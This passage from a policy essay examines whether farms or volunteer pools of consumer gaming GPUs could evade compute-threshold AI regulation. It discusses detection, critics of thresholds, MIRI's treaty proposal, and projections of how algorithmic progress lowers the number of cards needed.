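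Volunteer pools have a different weakness in that they have to recruit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that pooled gaming cards would pose "major problems" for verification and that preventing such pools could threaten people's privacy, but it predicts that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large pool. An organiser might only have to ask friends to get 110 cards, but would have to advertise to recruit 11,100 strangers. Detection therefore also works best at the thresholds that are already hardest to reach.

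Reinforcement learning could weaken these arguments because it needs little communication. Transformer raised this possibility in March 2025, and Erdil stressed how uncertain it was. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause is unclear.

### Is compute still worth regulating?

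Some critics think compute thresholds are a mistake whatever hardware people use. Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. This objection is serious, but gaming cards add little to it, because a small model with dangerous abilities would fall below a high threshold whether someone trained it on gaming cards or in a data centre.

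Mueller, another critic whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Gaming cards make his argument stronger for low thresholds. A government enforcing a limit of 10^22 FLOP against everyone would have to account for groups of 11 cards. At 10^26 FLOP, it could ignore almost every card owner in the world, because even 100,000 cards would barely be enough.

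Kryś and colleagues also reject the idea that compute no longer matters. Low-communication training changes where people can use chips, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. Large companies can adopt the same methods and still have far more hardware, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. They want a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer cards, which would help settle how widely Mueller's argument applies.

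Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds even though they are hard to enforce. MIRI explains that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI, and that regulators can't measure a model's abilities until it exists. It therefore prefers to set the limit below today's best models. It also expects that, by the time any treaty takes effect, better algorithms will make it possible to train a more capable model with 10^24 FLOP.

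MIRI accepts that smaller clusters are harder to detect. It says that 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice than 1,000, and that a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Its lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to be high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. That seems right for gaming cards, since a single RTX 4090 would need five and a half years to reach it.

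### How the answer changes each year

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Scher and colleagues use this estimate, as does MIRI, although MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. It had not yet published that analysis. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone brought about as much improvement as two years of average progress.

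Gaming cards improve more slowly. The 16-bit training speed of NVIDIA's top gaming card rose from 71 TFLOP/s with the RTX 3090, launched in September 2020, to 209.5 TFLOP/s with the RTX 5090, launched in January 2025. That is growth of about 28% a year. Most of the gain came with the RTX 4090 in 2022, and growth since then has been about 11% a year.

The table uses the 28% rate and assumes that owners keep replacing their cards. It applies to a farm, so it leaves out the penalties for training over the internet.

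| Years from now | Cards to cross 10^25 FLOP | Compute to match today's 10^25 FLOP model | Cards to match that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,100 | 10^25 | 11,100 |
| 1 | 8,700 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 750 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 200 |

After three years, faster cards alone would halve the number needed to cross the threshold, while the number needed to match today's model would fall by a factor of more than 50, mostly because of better algorithms. If some of the algorithmic improvement comes from smaller models reaching the same quality, memory and upload speed would also become less of a problem. Even if card speed grew by only 11% a year, the farm would need only about 300 cards to match today's model after three years.

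Regulators can respond by changing the threshold, which many of its defenders see only as a first filter. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews. Reaching it would then take ten times as many gaming cards. More models would also fall below the threshold, so the Commission would have to rely more on its power to designate them individually. Ansari also cites Jones, who warns that such updates are slow and tend to lag behind advances in algorithms.

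Aarne and Petrie offer a more general defence. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, which can use their stronger models to develop protection against weaker ones. On this view, regulators should focus on the most advanced models at any given time instead of trying to keep a fixed level of capability permanently out of reach. If they are right, it matters less that gaming cards will eventually be able to produce today's models. The argument is weaker for abilities that are easier to use for attack than for protection, which Scher and colleagues expect in areas such as biological weapons.

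A treaty meant to stop capabilities from advancing can't raise its thresholds as frontier training uses more compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, though the change needs the governing council's approval to last more than 30 days. But to offset a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall to a third of its previous level each year. Starting from 48 RTX 4090s, it would be 16 cards after one year, five after two, and fewer than two after three.

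Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at this rate. They add that monitoring these computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable in any case. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself.
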